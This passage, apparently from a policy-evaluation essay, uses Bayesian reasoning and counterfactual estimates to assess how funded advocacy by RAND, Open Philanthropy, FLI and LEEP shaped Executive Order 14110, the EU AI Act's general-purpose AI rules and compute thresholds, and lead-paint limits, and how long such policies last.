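0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.305 ≈ 0.89.

The evaluator has the same two documents in both cases. The difference comes entirely from a judgement about what officials would have done otherwise, which neither document contains.

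The higher chance of coincidence seems closer to the truth. People tend to set compute thresholds at powers of ten, and there were only a few to choose from. Alstott described 10^26 as several times larger than any AI system yet made, so an official who wanted a round number that would cover the next generation of models but not the current one would have arrived at it quite easily. There were other options, and EU negotiators chose 10^25 for their own law that December. But if Matheny had proposed a less round number, such as 3.7 × 10^25, and the order had used it, the match would have been much stronger evidence against coincidence.

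As in the hoop test, a mismatch would have weakened the claim more than the match strengthened it. If the order had used some other number, the same assumptions (a 0.1 chance of a mismatch if C is true, 0.6 if it is false) would have cut the probability of C from 0.3 to about 0.07.

Cruz's letter cites a Politico report that RAND's senior information scientist, a title that fits Alstott, and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4. If such a report is four times as likely when C is true as when it is false, the probability of C rises from 0.49 to 0.79. The factor of four is another guess, and perhaps too high, because someone can draft a section without choosing its numbers.

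This evidence is easy to count twice. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* also describes RAND as having heavily shaped the order, but it relies on Politico for its account of RAND's ties to the movement worried about AI catastrophe. Cruz and the Daily Beast had read the same reporting as everyone else and, as far as we know, had no inside knowledge of the drafting. An evaluator who treated them and Politico as three independent sources, each with a multiplier of four, would reach an inflated 0.98.

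### Other routes to the same text

The 0.4 stands for all the ways the White House could have reached the figure without RAND.

One possibility is that White House staff and RAND staff read the same papers and reached the same number separately. RAND did not invent the idea of governing AI through computing power. At the hearing where Alstott testified, Senator Mitt Romney said in his opening remarks, before Alstott spoke, that "some have suggested" tracking powerful chips to see who makes them and where they go (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). Muehlhauser's list, which he did not present as original, was older still. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that by October several new and well-funded groups were pressing lawmakers on AI, some of them for limits on advanced models.

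Most of the groups Matsakis describes had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and received money from donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder. If the White House got its threshold from another Open Philanthropy grantee, Open Philanthropy might deserve as much credit as before, even though RAND would deserve none for the number. Evaluators call this difficulty of dividing responsibility the attribution problem. It can be easier to show that a network of grantees had influence than to identify which grant did.

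Company support is another route. Matheny told Congress that many AI firms were calling for government oversight because "it's good for business". *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) finds that industry has gained extensive influence over the US debate on regulating general-purpose AI, and warns that regulation can end up serving companies over the public. The comparison with Alstott's six points fits this explanation fairly well. The order included the part that burdened large developers least, a duty to report things they mostly knew already, but left out independent review and the power to hold back a model. The limits of presidential power would lead to the same pattern, however, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two shaped the order.

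The third route is the hardest to separate from RAND's influence. Officials may have held these views before RAND proposed anything, and some of RAND's people had recently been officials. Alstott had served on the National Security Council and in the White House science office, and had earlier managed AI projects at the intelligence research agency that Matheny directed. The order was signed 41 days after Alstott's testimony. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and assigns tasks across much of the government, so drafting must have been well under way when he spoke. He may have been telling the Senate what he had already told the White House, or what former colleagues had told him they were planning. The public record would look the same in either case, but in the second the influence would have run from the government to RAND.

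These explanations can all be partly true. The *2019 Addendum* to an article on process tracing by the political scientist David Collier draws on work by Sherry Zaks to note that rival explanations are sometimes mutually exclusive but can also coincide or include one another. An official might have already wanted a threshold, learned from a company's staff that it could accept one, and then asked a friend at RAND what number to use. The calculation above is too simple for such a case because it considers only two possibilities, "RAND caused it" and "RAND did not". An evaluator could do better by asking separately who made the White House want reports, who suggested using compute, and who chose 10^26.

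### People as a channel

Much of the influence that critics attribute to Open Philanthropy comes through the careers it funds rather than through documents. In October 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's finding that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led the work on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was promoting a plan to license AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in government, but many of Politico's sources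 called it a conflict of interest.

Cruz's letter names the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI staff in agencies and think tanks, including RAND, with Open Philanthropy's support. Matheny sat on its board. These links are real, but each is only weak evidence of influence. One fellow worked for the House Science Committee, before which Matheny testified in June, but the committee could easily have thought of inviting the president of RAND to a hearing on AI without a fellow's help. To show influence, an investigator would need to know what a fellow wrote or argued for, and what the office would have done with somebody else in the job.

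Ben Buchanan's case is better documented. He was directing a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET when Matheny, by then in the White House, brought him in to help with AI policy. According to paperwork obtained by the Washington Examiner, Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits and the federal government reimbursed it each month, so taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, bore the cost. Buchanan became a main architect of the limits on advanced chip exports to China. He says he followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

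CSET's funding may still have mattered. It gave Matheny an institution to build and Buchanan a place to develop his ideas, and it may have made both men easier to hire. But donors often support people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner concedes. When Open Philanthropy later gave RAND $2.5 million, one of its stated reasons was that Matheny's past work, including in the White House, had impressed it. Matheny's White House job came before that gift, so the funder can't count the job as a result of it.

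### Who gains from a large claim

Almost everyone who has described RAND's role has a reason to make it sound bigger or smaller than it was. Grantees want to show results to their funders, and funders want to show results to their donors. Hostile politicians also want RAND's influence to look large, but so that they can criticize it. Cruz wrote less than eight weeks before a presidential election, and presented the order as part of a Biden administration campaign to censor Americans. His argument worked better if donors had bought the order through a think tank than if officials had written it after listening to many people. He also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. That is false, although Moskovitz had been a major early investor in Anthropic, which is a fair reason for suspicion.

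When supporters and opponents agree that a group was powerful, their agreement is weak evidence of this if both would have said so whether or not it was true. Such claims have a likelihood ratio near one, so they barely change the estimate of the group's influence.

RAND's account of its role has changed in emphasis. According to Cruz, Matheny acknowledged a few days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House draft the order. After the press took an interest, a spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND has also said that Matheny had no role in crafting the order. These statements are compatible, since RAND's staff could have supplied recommendations as draft text without involving Matheny, their president. But once the press was interested, RAND had good reason to look less influential, because it describes itself as nonpartisan and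 runs four research centres for the federal government. Its acknowledgement that it contributed at all is therefore stronger evidence than most of what others have said about its role.

Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone there who had advised the government on the order. The most useful reply would be dated drafts from both RAND and the White House, which would show whether the 10^26 threshold was in the government's text before it was in RAND's.

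## Estimating what would have happened without the advocacy: the EU rules on general-purpose AI

Even a complete set of dated drafts would only show whose wording ended up in the law. An official who took a rule from a grantee might have taken a similar one from somebody else a month later, so a funder also needs to estimate what would have happened without the grantee. The EU's AI Act is a good test case because the original proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models, the final law had a whole chapter of them, and a donation-funded group had been asking for such rules almost from the start.

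### Two ways to state a counterfactual

Evaluators usually put the effect of a campaign in one of two forms. One is a change in probability. If a law is worth V and a campaign raises its chance of passing from p₀ to p₁, the expected gain is

(p₁ − p₀) × V.

A campaign that raises the chance of a law passing from 10% to 30% achieves as much as one that raises it from 70% to 90%, but the second is three times as likely to have a law to show its donors.

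The other form is a speed-up in years, which suits policies that would probably have come eventually. If a rule does B units of good a year and a campaign brings it forward by n years, the gain is B × n, even if the rule then stays in force for a century.

The two forms are closely related. Suppose that without a campaign a government has a 20% chance of adopting a rule at the end of each year, and that the campaign gets the rule adopted at once. During the first year the country has the rule only because of the campaign. The chance that this is still so is 80% in the second year and 64% in the third. Adding these up gives

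1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 / 0.2 = 5 years.

If the yearly chance had been 50%, the same campaign would have gained only two years.

Estimating the effect of advocacy on the AI Act requires both the change in the chance that general-purpose models were included and the delay if they had been left out. Legislators were already negotiating a large law, so advocates had a fixed period in which to get these models added, and another chance might not have come for years. If advocacy raised the chance of inclusion by ten percentage points, and missing the chance would have meant a five-year delay, then the advocacy brought the rules forward by an expected half a year.

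### How general-purpose AI got into the Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants was high-risk and carried strict duties, while a spam filter was not. A large language model fits this scheme badly because it has no single purpose. OpenAI had released one, GPT-3, in June 2020, but *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) points out that the Commission had settled on its approach in a white paper that February and kept to it.

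The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks and whose largest donor is the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, saw the gap early. In its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, dated 4 August 2021, FLI expected future systems to be even more general than GPT-3 and wanted developers to assess all of a system's uses and foreseeable misuses, not just a short list of stated purposes. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Risto Uuk (2026), who runs FLI's European policy work, uses the 2021 paper to argue that the gap was known before ChatGPT. He has an interest in this account, but the paper's date supports it, and he says that other stakeholders gave the same warning.

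Three months later, in November 2021, the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, circulated a draft with a new Article 52a on "general purpose AI systems". FLI's paper came first, so the claim that FLI prompted the article passes the hoop test on timing. But the article did nearly the opposite of what FLI had asked for. Selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring a company under the Act. Whoever put the system to a regulated use would count as its provider and carry the duties, so if a small firm built a hiring tool on GPT-3, that firm rather than OpenAI would be responsible for the whole system.

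An analyst reviewing the amendments on an online forum at the time judged that the change by itself weakened the Act, because it would let companies avoid assessments for the systems that most needed them. FLI's own side agreed, with Shrishak and Uuk (2022) writing in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* that the new article still failed to address the harms from these systems.

The Council had therefore addressed FLI's topic before it accepted FLI's demand. Someone searching official texts for the phrase "general purpose AI" would have recorded a success in November 2021, when the advocates thought they were losing. The forum analyst did see one advantage in the article, which was that it gave later drafters a place to put duties for general-purpose systems without burdening other AI developers. Later drafters did roughly that, so even the exemption may have helped, though as far as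 we know nobody planned it.

By May 2022, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had drafted its demand as legal text in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). The brief proposed that the original developer count as a provider, look for foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks and pass an assessment by an outside body before release. It is also good evidence that others were working on the issue. Its main economic argument, that an exemption would crush small firms downstream, comes from ALLAI, a responsible-AI group. It credits a version of its definition to Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament. It also notes that France, which had taken over the presidency, was reviewing comments from many member states while several parliamentary committees proposed amendments.

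OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Council was then one week from finishing its position on the AI Act, according to Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act inside the Commission (interview relayed in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*). That position put some duties on providers of general-purpose systems, but Corporate Europe Observatory complains in *Byte by byte* (2023) that it left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later.

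General-purpose AI had been in the drafts for a year when ChatGPT was released, and governments had largely negotiated the Council's first duties for developers, so the release can't explain either. Many accounts nonetheless start with ChatGPT. Boine and Rolnick write that policymakers noticed the gap and decided to add provisions after its release, and CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, says that models such as ChatGPT led lawmakers to add a parallel regime. This explanation is much more plausible for what came next. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted a position that wrote the duties into the law itself and had a separate article on "foundation models", its term for large models that other developers build on. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024)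 calls this the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI.

The final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission ended on 8 December 2023 with a deal on two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. Every developer of such a model must write technical documentation, respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model is in this upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

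A funder who wants credit for the rules has to say which part the advocacy changed. Without the advocacy, the Act might have had no rules for general-purpose models, rules but no separate tier for the most capable ones, or a separate tier with a threshold other than 10^25 FLOP.

### Would there have been any rules?

The EU would almost certainly have adopted some rules on general-purpose AI without the funded advocacy. By the end of 2022 the Council's text included some duties, Parliament had amendments, and at least four organisations had argued for such rules for different reasons. FLI worried mainly about catastrophe, ALLAI about fairness along the supply chain, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties about fundamental rights. Shortly before ChatGPT's release, Mozilla (2022) warned that the proposals might shift the burden of compliance from the companies that built the models to small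 companies that adapted them.

In the spring of 2023, another group joined that had little sympathy for FLI's outlook. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, wrote a brief with Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and a colleague from Mozilla. They argued that general-purpose AI had already caused many kinds of harm, that companies downstream could not repair faults built in during development, and that a developer should not escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. More than 50 people and organisations signed the brief. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* quotes the foundation's president, Mark Surman, warning against "being distracted by hype".

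FLI made much the same request about disclaimers that July. The Council's text let a developer avoid its duties by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions, and both camps wanted that clause removed. Parliament would have heard this demand even if FLI had closed its Brussels office in 2021.

However, AI Now also depends on foundation money. "What would have happened without FLI?" and "What would have happened without any funded advocacy?" are different questions, and the second has a less certain answer. A donor to FLI should ask the first. A foundation that funded several of these groups could reasonably ask the second, and would then need to consider how much members of Parliament such as Voss and governments such as France's would have done unprompted. They would probably have done a good deal, because ChatGPT changed the politics of AI in early 2023.

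FLI may also have influenced the Act through its open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In Silicon Continent's account of Mazzini's interview, the letter was part of the atmosphere of "apocalyptic scenarios" in which lawmakers added a new section to an almost finished law. If that is correct, FLI had more effect by frightening people than by proposing articles, and some of that effect was to make the law worse drafted. The letter's influence depended on ChatGPT, though, and the same letter would probably have had little effect a year earlier.

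### Would there have been a tier for the most capable models?

Advocacy could have mattered most here, because powerful people opposed the tier. In a paper it sent to policymakers that October, Google (2023) recommended rejecting a proposed tier for general-purpose systems "at scale". It wanted a code of practice for the most advanced models, and rules only for systems used in high-risk applications, which is close to the logic of Slovenia's Article 52a. In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models and called for codes of conduct instead.

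Other people were defending the tier. On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that applied tiers to general-purpose models and used codes of practice for those with systemic risk. Researchers, think tanks and civil society organisations signed a letter backing the approach of Spain, which by then held the Council presidency. Both sides could claim some success in the final deal. According to Agence Europe, it kept the codes that France, Germany and Italy wanted, but as a way for developers to comply with the law rather than as a replacement for it.

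FLI's July paper for the final negotiations doesn't ask for a compute-based tier, so a funder can't point to it as the source of that tier. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) backed the Council's practice of treating all general-purpose systems alike. They warned against Parliament's separate class of foundation models because a company could avoid the stricter class by keeping its model out of other firms' products. Anthropic's Claude, which they described as available only directly, would have escaped. They objected to sorting models by how companies sell them, not to sorting them by capability, so FLI could have welcomed a capability tier later without contradicting itself.

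The paper's other requests had mixed results. FLI wanted a central AI Office and the EU created one, but Parliament had already proposed it. FLI also wanted outside bodies to assess general-purpose systems before release, and developers to check what their customers were doing with them, but the Act required neither. FLI defined a general-purpose system as one that performs many distinct tasks, and called the word "distinct" crucial. The Council presidency's draft of 28 November still had "distinctive tasks", and the draft of 6 December had "distinct tasks". This match is weak evidence of FLI's influence, because any native speaker of English would have made the same correction.

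A stronger match is the December draft's passage on systemic risks, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", lower barriers to making chemical and biological weapons, and models that copy themselves. These concerns are typical of groups that worry about AI catastrophe. The drafters attributed them to "international approaches", and the phrases come almost word for word from two documents issued in the previous weeks. One was the declaration that the EU and more than two dozen countries signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit, and the other was a code of conduct agreed by the G7 group of rich democracies. Advocates had worked on those too, so funded ideas may well have reached the Act through London and the G7. An evaluator looking only at lobbying in Brussels would miss that route.

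A small calculation shows why it matters to keep these questions apart. The chance of getting a tier is the chance of any rules multiplied by the chance of a tier if there are rules. Suppose that without funded advocacy these were 95% and 50%, and that with it they were 98% and 60%:

without: 0.95 × 0.50 ≈ 0.48

with: 0.98 × 0.60 ≈ 0.59.

The advocacy added about 11 percentage points. If it had changed only the first probability, it would have added 1.5 points. These numbers are guesses, but the gap between them is probably real, because the rules as a whole had broad support and the tier nearly failed. Putting general-purpose AI on the agenda, which a funder might claim as its success, was probably the step that needed advocacy least.

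### Why 10^25?

The threshold changed in the last ten days of the negotiations. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note from the Spanish presidency dated 28 November, contains a draft that sets it at 10^26. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), from about 6 December, sets it at 10^25. Several other things changed in the same week.

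| | Draft of 28 November | Draft of about 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Threshold for reach | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | None |
| Duty to evaluate models with standard methods | All general-purpose models | Upper tier only |
| Adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Not required | Upper tier only |
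| Reporting of energy use | Not required | Upper tier only |
| Exemption for open-source models | A question to member states | In the text, with exceptions |

The later draft shows signs of haste. Its drafters deleted point (b), the criterion about a model's reach, but left in a reference to "points a) and b)", so the new point (b) refers to itself.

The changes in these rows look like the outcome of a bargain. The upper tier would include more models based on compute and none based on popularity. Developers in that tier would have more obligations, and those below it would have fewer. Neither draft records who asked for what. Parliament may have wanted the lower compute threshold, and governments may have wanted relief for smaller developers such as France's Mistral, but this is a guess.

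The best public explanation of the number comes from a Commission briefing for journalists a few days after the deal. According to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, an official said the figure was meant to capture roughly the frontier models of the time. The official also said that negotiators had not discussed whether particular models such as GPT-4 or Gemini would fall above it, which is a little hard to reconcile with the first statement. Companies would have to calculate their own compute use. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply* objected that this left it completely unclear which companies the stricter rules would apply to.

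The official's explanation is consistent with the models that existed at the time. Hacker (2023), a law professor who thought the threshold too high, wrote the day after the deal that to his knowledge only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded 10^25. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reports that by July 2024 one model on the EU market, Inflection-2, had officially exceeded the threshold, and outside estimates put a few more above it. A threshold of 10^26 would have left the upper tier empty.

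The 10^26 in the November draft may have come from Biden's executive order, which had been issued four weeks earlier and used the same figure. If so, a number that RAND had promoted in Washington reached an EU draft and was then dropped. The idea of using a compute threshold did not depend on the order. Google was already calling such thresholds "unsuitable to determine risk" in October, so somebody in Brussels must have been considering them.

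The difference between 10^25 and 10^26 matters in practice. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, observes that a developer above either threshold should expect to spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies concerned. The EU's threshold is also quickly becoming outdated, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expects tens of models to pass it within months. But the choice of 10^25 provides little evidence that advocacy had an influence. Negotiators wanted a round number that would cover GPT-4 and not much else, and 10^25 was close to the only one available. They didn't need an advocate to suggest it, and if one did, the effect was probably small.

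### Four methods and how they fail

Evaluators have several ways to estimate what would have happened, and the AI Act illustrates the weakness of each.

**Eliminating rival explanations** means listing every plausible cause and ruling out those that fail a hoop test. The dates, for example, rule out ChatGPT as the origin of the topic. The problem, as with the executive order, is that political causes usually act together. ChatGPT can be ruled out as the cause of Article 52a but is still a strong candidate for the cause of Parliament's stricter text. AI Now, FLI and Voss can't be ruled out, because each did something that would have helped. The list may also omit the real cause. A list based on Brussels lobbying records, for example, would have left out the G7.

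**Interviews with drafters** can provide information about conversations that were never documented. Mazzini, for example, could describe the mood in the Commission. But he gave his interview in 2025, and by then he doubted whether AI technology should be regulated at all and wanted the EU to stop the law or change it substantially. Those views give him a reason to remember the general-purpose rules as a product of panic, while Uuk has the opposite reason to remember them as a product of foresight. Mazzini also worked for the Commission, whereas the early changes came from the Council and Parliament, so he may not have seen how they began. Even an honest drafter would have to guess what would have happened without FLI, though with better information than most people have.

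A third method is to **compare jurisdictions**. ChatGPT reached most of the world at about the same time, so differences between governments might reveal the effect of advocacy. China had binding rules on generative AI services by August 2023 without any comparable campaign by Western-funded charities, which suggests that a large state could easily regulate after ChatGPT on its own initiative, although China's rules were largely about controlling what chatbots say. Britain and the United States had plenty of funded advocacy in 2023, but Britain passed no AI statute that year and the United States got an executive order. This is some evidence that advocacy had little effect, but unlike the EU, neither country had a comprehensive AI law halfway through its legislature, and that difference probably explains more than the number of lobbyists does. Governments also copy each other, so the cases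 aren't independent. With only three or four large jurisdictions that differ in many ways, a comparison can rule out simple explanations, such as that ChatGPT forced every government to act in the same way, but it can't measure how much advocacy mattered.

**Forecasts recorded beforehand** avoid hindsight, which makes whatever happened look inevitable. If FLI's donors had written down in July 2021 that the Act had a 30% chance of covering general-purpose AI by 2024, that figure would be useful now. But forecasters normally allow for the campaigns they expect, so the chance without FLI would be lower by an unknown amount. A funder would need to ask for two forecasts, one if it makes the grant and another if it doesn't. Only one of them could be tested, because only one of those cases will happen. Over many grants and rejected applications, the forecasts could be tested as a group. For a single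 law, they mainly show what reasonable people believed before they knew the result.

ChatGPT is the hardest problem for this method. A good forecaster in 2021 would have given little weight to a chatbot gaining 100 million users in two months, so almost any forecast from that year would understate how likely the rules were to pass without advocacy. The funder would then take credit for ChatGPT's effect on the rules. One solution is to update the forecasts after each major event, so that the funder has a figure from January 2023 as well as July 2021. The funder can then assess advocacy before and after ChatGPT separately. The earlier advocacy looks better in some respects, because FLI had already spent more than a year preparing legal text and getting to know officials when interest became widespread.

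Together these methods support the rough judgement that funded advocacy probably changed the chance of having any general-purpose rules by only a few percentage points, and the chance of an upper tier by perhaps 5 to 20. There is no good evidence that it affected the choice of 10^25 as the threshold. Someone who knew the negotiations from the inside might put the upper-tier figure well outside that range. Dividing the effect among FLI, AI Now and the other groups is a separate problem.

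### An easier case: lead in paint

The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), a charity founded in 2020, also tries to change government policy with donated money, but it can estimate its effect much more convincingly. It persuades governments to restrict lead in paint. Lead damages children's brains, and some poorer countries have no limit on lead in paint or don't enforce their limit. In Malawi, its first country, LEEP bought paint from shops and sent it to a laboratory. Many samples contained more than 90 parts per million of lead, the UN's recommended limit. LEEP took the results to the national standards bureau, which agreed to start monitoring paint for lead.

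LEEP's published estimate for its Malawi programme was about $14 per disability-adjusted life year (DALY) averted. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. LEEP assumed that Malawi would eventually have acted on lead paint anyway, and counted only the benefit of that happening sooner because of its work.

If the cost and the yearly benefit stay the same, halving the assumed speed-up doubles the cost per DALY to $28, and quartering it raises the cost to $56. Even $56 would be cheap by the standards of global health. This helps an evaluator, because nobody can establish the true speed-up and the programme looks worthwhile across a wide range of estimates.

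The speed-up is also easier to estimate for lead paint than for anything in the AI Act. Dozens of countries have had no effective limit on lead paint, few other organisations were pressing most of them, and no event like the release of ChatGPT changed the politics everywhere at once, so an evaluator can look at how often such countries act on their own. If 4% do so each year, the average wait is 1 / 0.04 = 25 years. But LEEP prefers countries where officials seem willing to listen, and those countries might have acted sooner than average without it. If the yearly chance in a chosen country is really 10%, the average wait falls to 10 years, and the benefit of LEEP's work falls too.

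Paint can also be tested again later. When LEEP went back to the shops in Malawi, it found that the market share of paint brands with lead had fallen by about half. This shows that manufacturers changed what they sold, which the existence of a regulation can't show, but also that some brands still contained lead. It doesn't prove that LEEP caused the whole fall, since some manufacturers might have switched anyway as lead-free ingredients became easier to buy. Testing paint over the same period in a similar country without a programme would help to separate LEEP's effect from changes that would have happened anyway.

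An evaluator of the AI Act can check whether a developer has published its documents or reported an incident, but has no laboratory test for how much a model adds to the risk of catastrophe. The evaluator also cannot observe what would have happened in the EU if FLI had never written its paper.

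## Checking whether the policy lasts and is enforced

LEEP could check on its policy by buying more paint. An evaluator of Executive Order 14110 can check more quickly, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 448 days after President Biden signed it.

Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revoked Order 14110, which is 59th on its list of 78 cancelled Biden administration actions. Some writers instead credit Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which Trump signed three days later. The mistake is understandable, because Order 14179 begins by stating that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", and Trump credited it with the revocation in a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework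 for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). But Order 14179 already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", and the White House named Order 14148 in a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House.

Order 14148, which revoked Biden's AI order, also offers some evidence of why it was revoked. It opens with complaints about diversity programmes, border policy and climate spending, and mentions AI only in its list of revoked orders. The AI order's inclusion was deliberate, since Republicans had promised to repeal it in their 2024 platform. But Trump revoked it along with many of Biden's other orders, and only afterwards told officials to review its results.

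### What the order had achieved by then

The order mainly required developers to submit reports, which the Commerce Department tried to collect in two stages. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies that it believed were building very large models or planning to. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, companies would have had to notify the department of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the order's limit, that they planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer detailed questions about security and safety tests. The department expected the paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies.

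The Biden administration never finalized the proposal. Trump's general freeze on new regulations then stopped it, according to *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards. The same thing happened to a proposed rule on foreign customers who train large models on American cloud computers.

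The reporting duty therefore produced one survey. The law keeps companies' answers confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether officials learned anything from them. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds in September 2024, and that the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". On the scale used to grade Muehlhauser's 12 ideas, reporting was a binding rule for just under a year, but it applied to very few models, if any.

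Other parts of the order lasted longer. An industry representative told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that agencies had already finished many of the reports and recommendations the order asked for, and that these would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced them. The US AI Safety Institute also survived. The Biden administration announced it a day after the order, and many people connect the two, but Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the institute rested on older Commerce Department powers. A funder seeking lasting influence in 2023 would have done better to support the institute than the threshold, though the threshold was easier to find in an official text.

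### Losing a policy without repealing it

Repeal is the easiest loss to see because it is dated and documented. A policy can also be diluted while remaining in force. Order 14179 gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos on how federal agencies buy and use AI. The replacements, issued that April, merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories of AI into one called "high-impact" and kept a shorter list of minimum safeguards. An advocate of the original safeguards would have to compare the old and new memos clause by clause to see how much was left.

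Officials can also stop enforcing a rule while it is still formally in force, as they did with the scorecard's export rule on AI chips and model weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it. Thompson Hine (2025), a law firm, noted that officials had been told not to enforce the rule, although the formal notice of rescission was still to come. A replacement has been slow to appear. In March 2026 the department withdrew a draft that would have required US approval for AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

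A compute threshold can lose its purpose even if officials enforce it faithfully. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using

10^26 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations,

far below the threshold. Meanwhile companies build larger clusters, so more and more models pass the threshold, including some that are no longer near the frontier. The rule ends up missing some dangerous models and covering many ordinary ones. LawAI recommends stating the law's purpose in its text, reviewing the threshold periodically and naming a capable body to update it. The Commerce Department had planned to update its thresholds, and the EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the figure of 10^25 without a new law. Such a power also makes it easier to raise a threshold until it covers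 almost nobody.

### How long to expect a policy to last

In the simplest case, a policy has the same chance of repeal, h, at the end of every year. It is in force for the whole first year, has a chance of 1 − h of being there in the second, (1 − h)^2 in the third, and so on. The expected life is the sum:

1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)^2 + … = 1/h years.

A policy with a 10% chance of repeal each year lasts ten years on average, and one with a 25% chance lasts four. A few long-lived policies pull these averages up. At 10% a year, more than half of policies have been repealed after seven years, and only about a third last ten years.

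Repeal also reduces what a campaign gains by getting a rule adopted early. In the earlier example, a government that had a 20% chance each year of acting on its own adopted a rule at once because of a campaign, which gained five years. That assumed the rule was permanent. If it has a 25% yearly chance of repeal, a year counts as a gain only if the rule has survived and the government would not yet have acted alone. The chance of both shrinks each year by a factor of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the gain falls to

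1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 years.

Even this may be generous, because a rule adopted later and with broader support might have lasted longer.

A constant yearly chance is a poor description of executive orders, which are fairly safe until a hostile president takes office. In October 2023 the next inauguration was less than 15 months away. An evaluator might have given the Republicans an even chance of winning, and a Republican president an 80% chance of revoking the order. That makes a 40% chance of losing it in January 2025. If it faced the same 40% risk at every later inauguration and none in between, its expected life was

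1.2 + 4 × (0.6 + 0.6^2 + 0.6^3 + …) = 1.2 + 6 = 7.2 years.

A funder who wrote "about seven years" in a grant assessment would have been right on average, but the most likely single lifespan was 448 days, which is how long the order lasted. Anyone could have made this estimate before the order was signed, because the inauguration date was already known, although the probabilities are guesses.

### What happened to earlier policies

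Research on other laws and orders helps with choosing h. Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) follows US executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013 and finds that they were at greater risk of being revoked when the president in office was ideologically far from the one who had signed them. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell's *After Enactment* (2010) tracks federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 and finds that they were more likely to end once the party make-up of Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created them. Both findings fit Order 14110 well, and both suggest that an evaluator should give more weight to who might win the next elections than to an average over all policies.

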